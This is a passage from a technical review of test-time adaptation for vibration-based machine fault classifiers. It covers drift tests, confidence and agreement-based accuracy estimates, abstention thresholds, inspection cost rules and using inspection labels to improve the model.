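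Engineers can adapt a model occasionally instead of continuously and keep it fixed in between. This lets them test each new version on stored fault recordings before using it. In *BoTTA*, Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025) recommend this approach for small devices, but they found that many methods perform poorly when there is little adaptation data or when it lacks some of the classes.

The order of the stream can also be useful. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a filter that learns how often one class follows another and combines this with each new prediction. Suppose a healthy bearing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming faulty between windows, faults never heal, and the classifier gives each new window a 90% probability of damage. If the filter starts out nearly certain that the bearing is healthy, it needs four such windows before it rates damage as more likely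 than not. Like waiting for several alarms in a row, this suppresses isolated errors but does not help against a misleading cue that persists.

### Noticing failure without labels

*Tests for a change in the inputs* compare recent signals with a reference period. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, takes the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of a feature:

D = max over v of |F_ref(v) − F_now(v)|

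With 1,000 independent windows in each period, a D above 0.061 is significant at the 5% level. A shift of only 0.2 standard deviations gives a D of about 0.08, so the test is sensitive. But if overlap and shared conditions make the 1,000 windows worth only 50 independent ones, the threshold should be 0.27, and a test that still uses 0.061 will constantly raise false alarms.

Such a test detects changes in the model's inputs, so it is an unreliable warning of lost accuracy. A harmless change of load can alter the strength of the vibration enough to raise an alarm while the classifier remains accurate. The test can also miss a concept shift. If a technician swaps the sensor cables of two similar motors, both sets of signals look normal, but the model now attributes each motor's faults to the other.

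Sensor drift and bearing damage both change the model's inputs, so an alarm may indicate either one. An engineer can tell them apart by checking something the bearing does not affect, such as the sensor's response to a calibrated shaker.

*Confidence-based estimates* use the model's average confidence to estimate its accuracy. This works if the probabilities are still calibrated on the current data. It would fail in one of the motor tests in *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions*. At 40 newton-metres, with an unbalanced supply voltage as the fault, the unadapted network was right 37% of the time, and its average calibration error was 0.545. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 92% (0.371 + 0.545).

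Adaptation can make this estimate even less reliable, because TENT raises confidence whether or not the predictions are right. In the middle row of the table, the same calculation gives an average confidence of up to 98%, although accuracy is 53%.

*Agreement between models* requires two or more networks trained separately, for example with different random seeds. Where two networks give different answers, at least one is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the share of windows on which they disagree. If they disagree on 20% of windows, their average error rate is at least 10%. This lower limit requires no assumption about the target machine.

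Treating the disagreement itself as an estimate of the error needs a stronger assumption. Suppose that a share p_k of many retrained networks votes for class k, and that these shares match how often each class is really present. Two of the networks then disagree with probability

1 − Σ_k p_k²

which is also the probability that one of them is wrong. The estimate fails when the networks share a mistake. After the Paderborn rig slowed to 900 rpm, Nagaswetha and Pathak's network missed nearly all the damage. Two networks that both call every window healthy agree perfectly, even if two thirds of their answers are wrong.

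Comparing an adapted model with its frozen original takes fewer resources, and Lim and colleagues use this comparison to decide how strongly to limit further changes. It shows how far the two models have diverged, but not which is right.

### Refusing, inspecting and labelling

A model can be set to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold. Its performance then has two measures, coverage (the share of windows it answers) and the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but it lowers the error rate only if answers with higher confidence are more often right.

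The machine tests described above score every window, so they do not give the error rate when a model answers only a chosen share of windows. Mussard and colleagues let models reject unknown classes in data from wearable sensors, but reported H-scores instead of that error rate. Refusing to answer when confidence is low gives little protection against a model that is confidently wrong, as a rough calculation for the voltage fault shows. If the average confidence was 92%, a rule that refuses below 80% would have answered at least 58% of the windows. Only 37% of all windows had a correct prediction, so at least 36% of the answers would have been wrong.

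The model can also reject signals that lie far from its training data, which may catch some of these cases. The motor keeps running after any rejection, so the maintenance team needs a fallback, such as a simple vibration limit or a visit by a technician.

If p is the probability of damage, an inspection is worthwhile when

p × cost of a missed fault > cost of an inspection

If a missed fault costs 50 times as much as an inspection, the team should inspect any machine whose fault probability is above 2%. This rule requires calibrated probabilities. Inspecting only flagged machines does not reveal the faults the model misses, so the team should also inspect some machines picked at random from those the model calls healthy. If it inspects 60 of these and all are undamaged, the share of damaged machines among those called healthy is below about 5% with 95% confidence.

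Each inspection produces a label, which can also improve the model. In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation by Synergizing Active Learning and Model Selection* (2024), a few labels supplied during use cut TENT's error on corrupted photographs from 27.8 to 15.9%. When the batch size varied, the error fell from 35.9 to 16.4%. Part of the benefit came from using the labels to choose the settings. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) distributes a fixed number of labels over time by comparing each batch's likely usefulness with that of earlier batches.

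Labeling may require removing the bearing, so the engineer should select bearings rather than individual windows, because the ten most uncertain windows may all come from the same bearing. Bearings that staff remove on schedule can provide more labels with little extra work. Uncertain cases are useful for training, but testing on them would underestimate the model's accuracy, so the engineer should measure accuracy on the randomly chosen machines.
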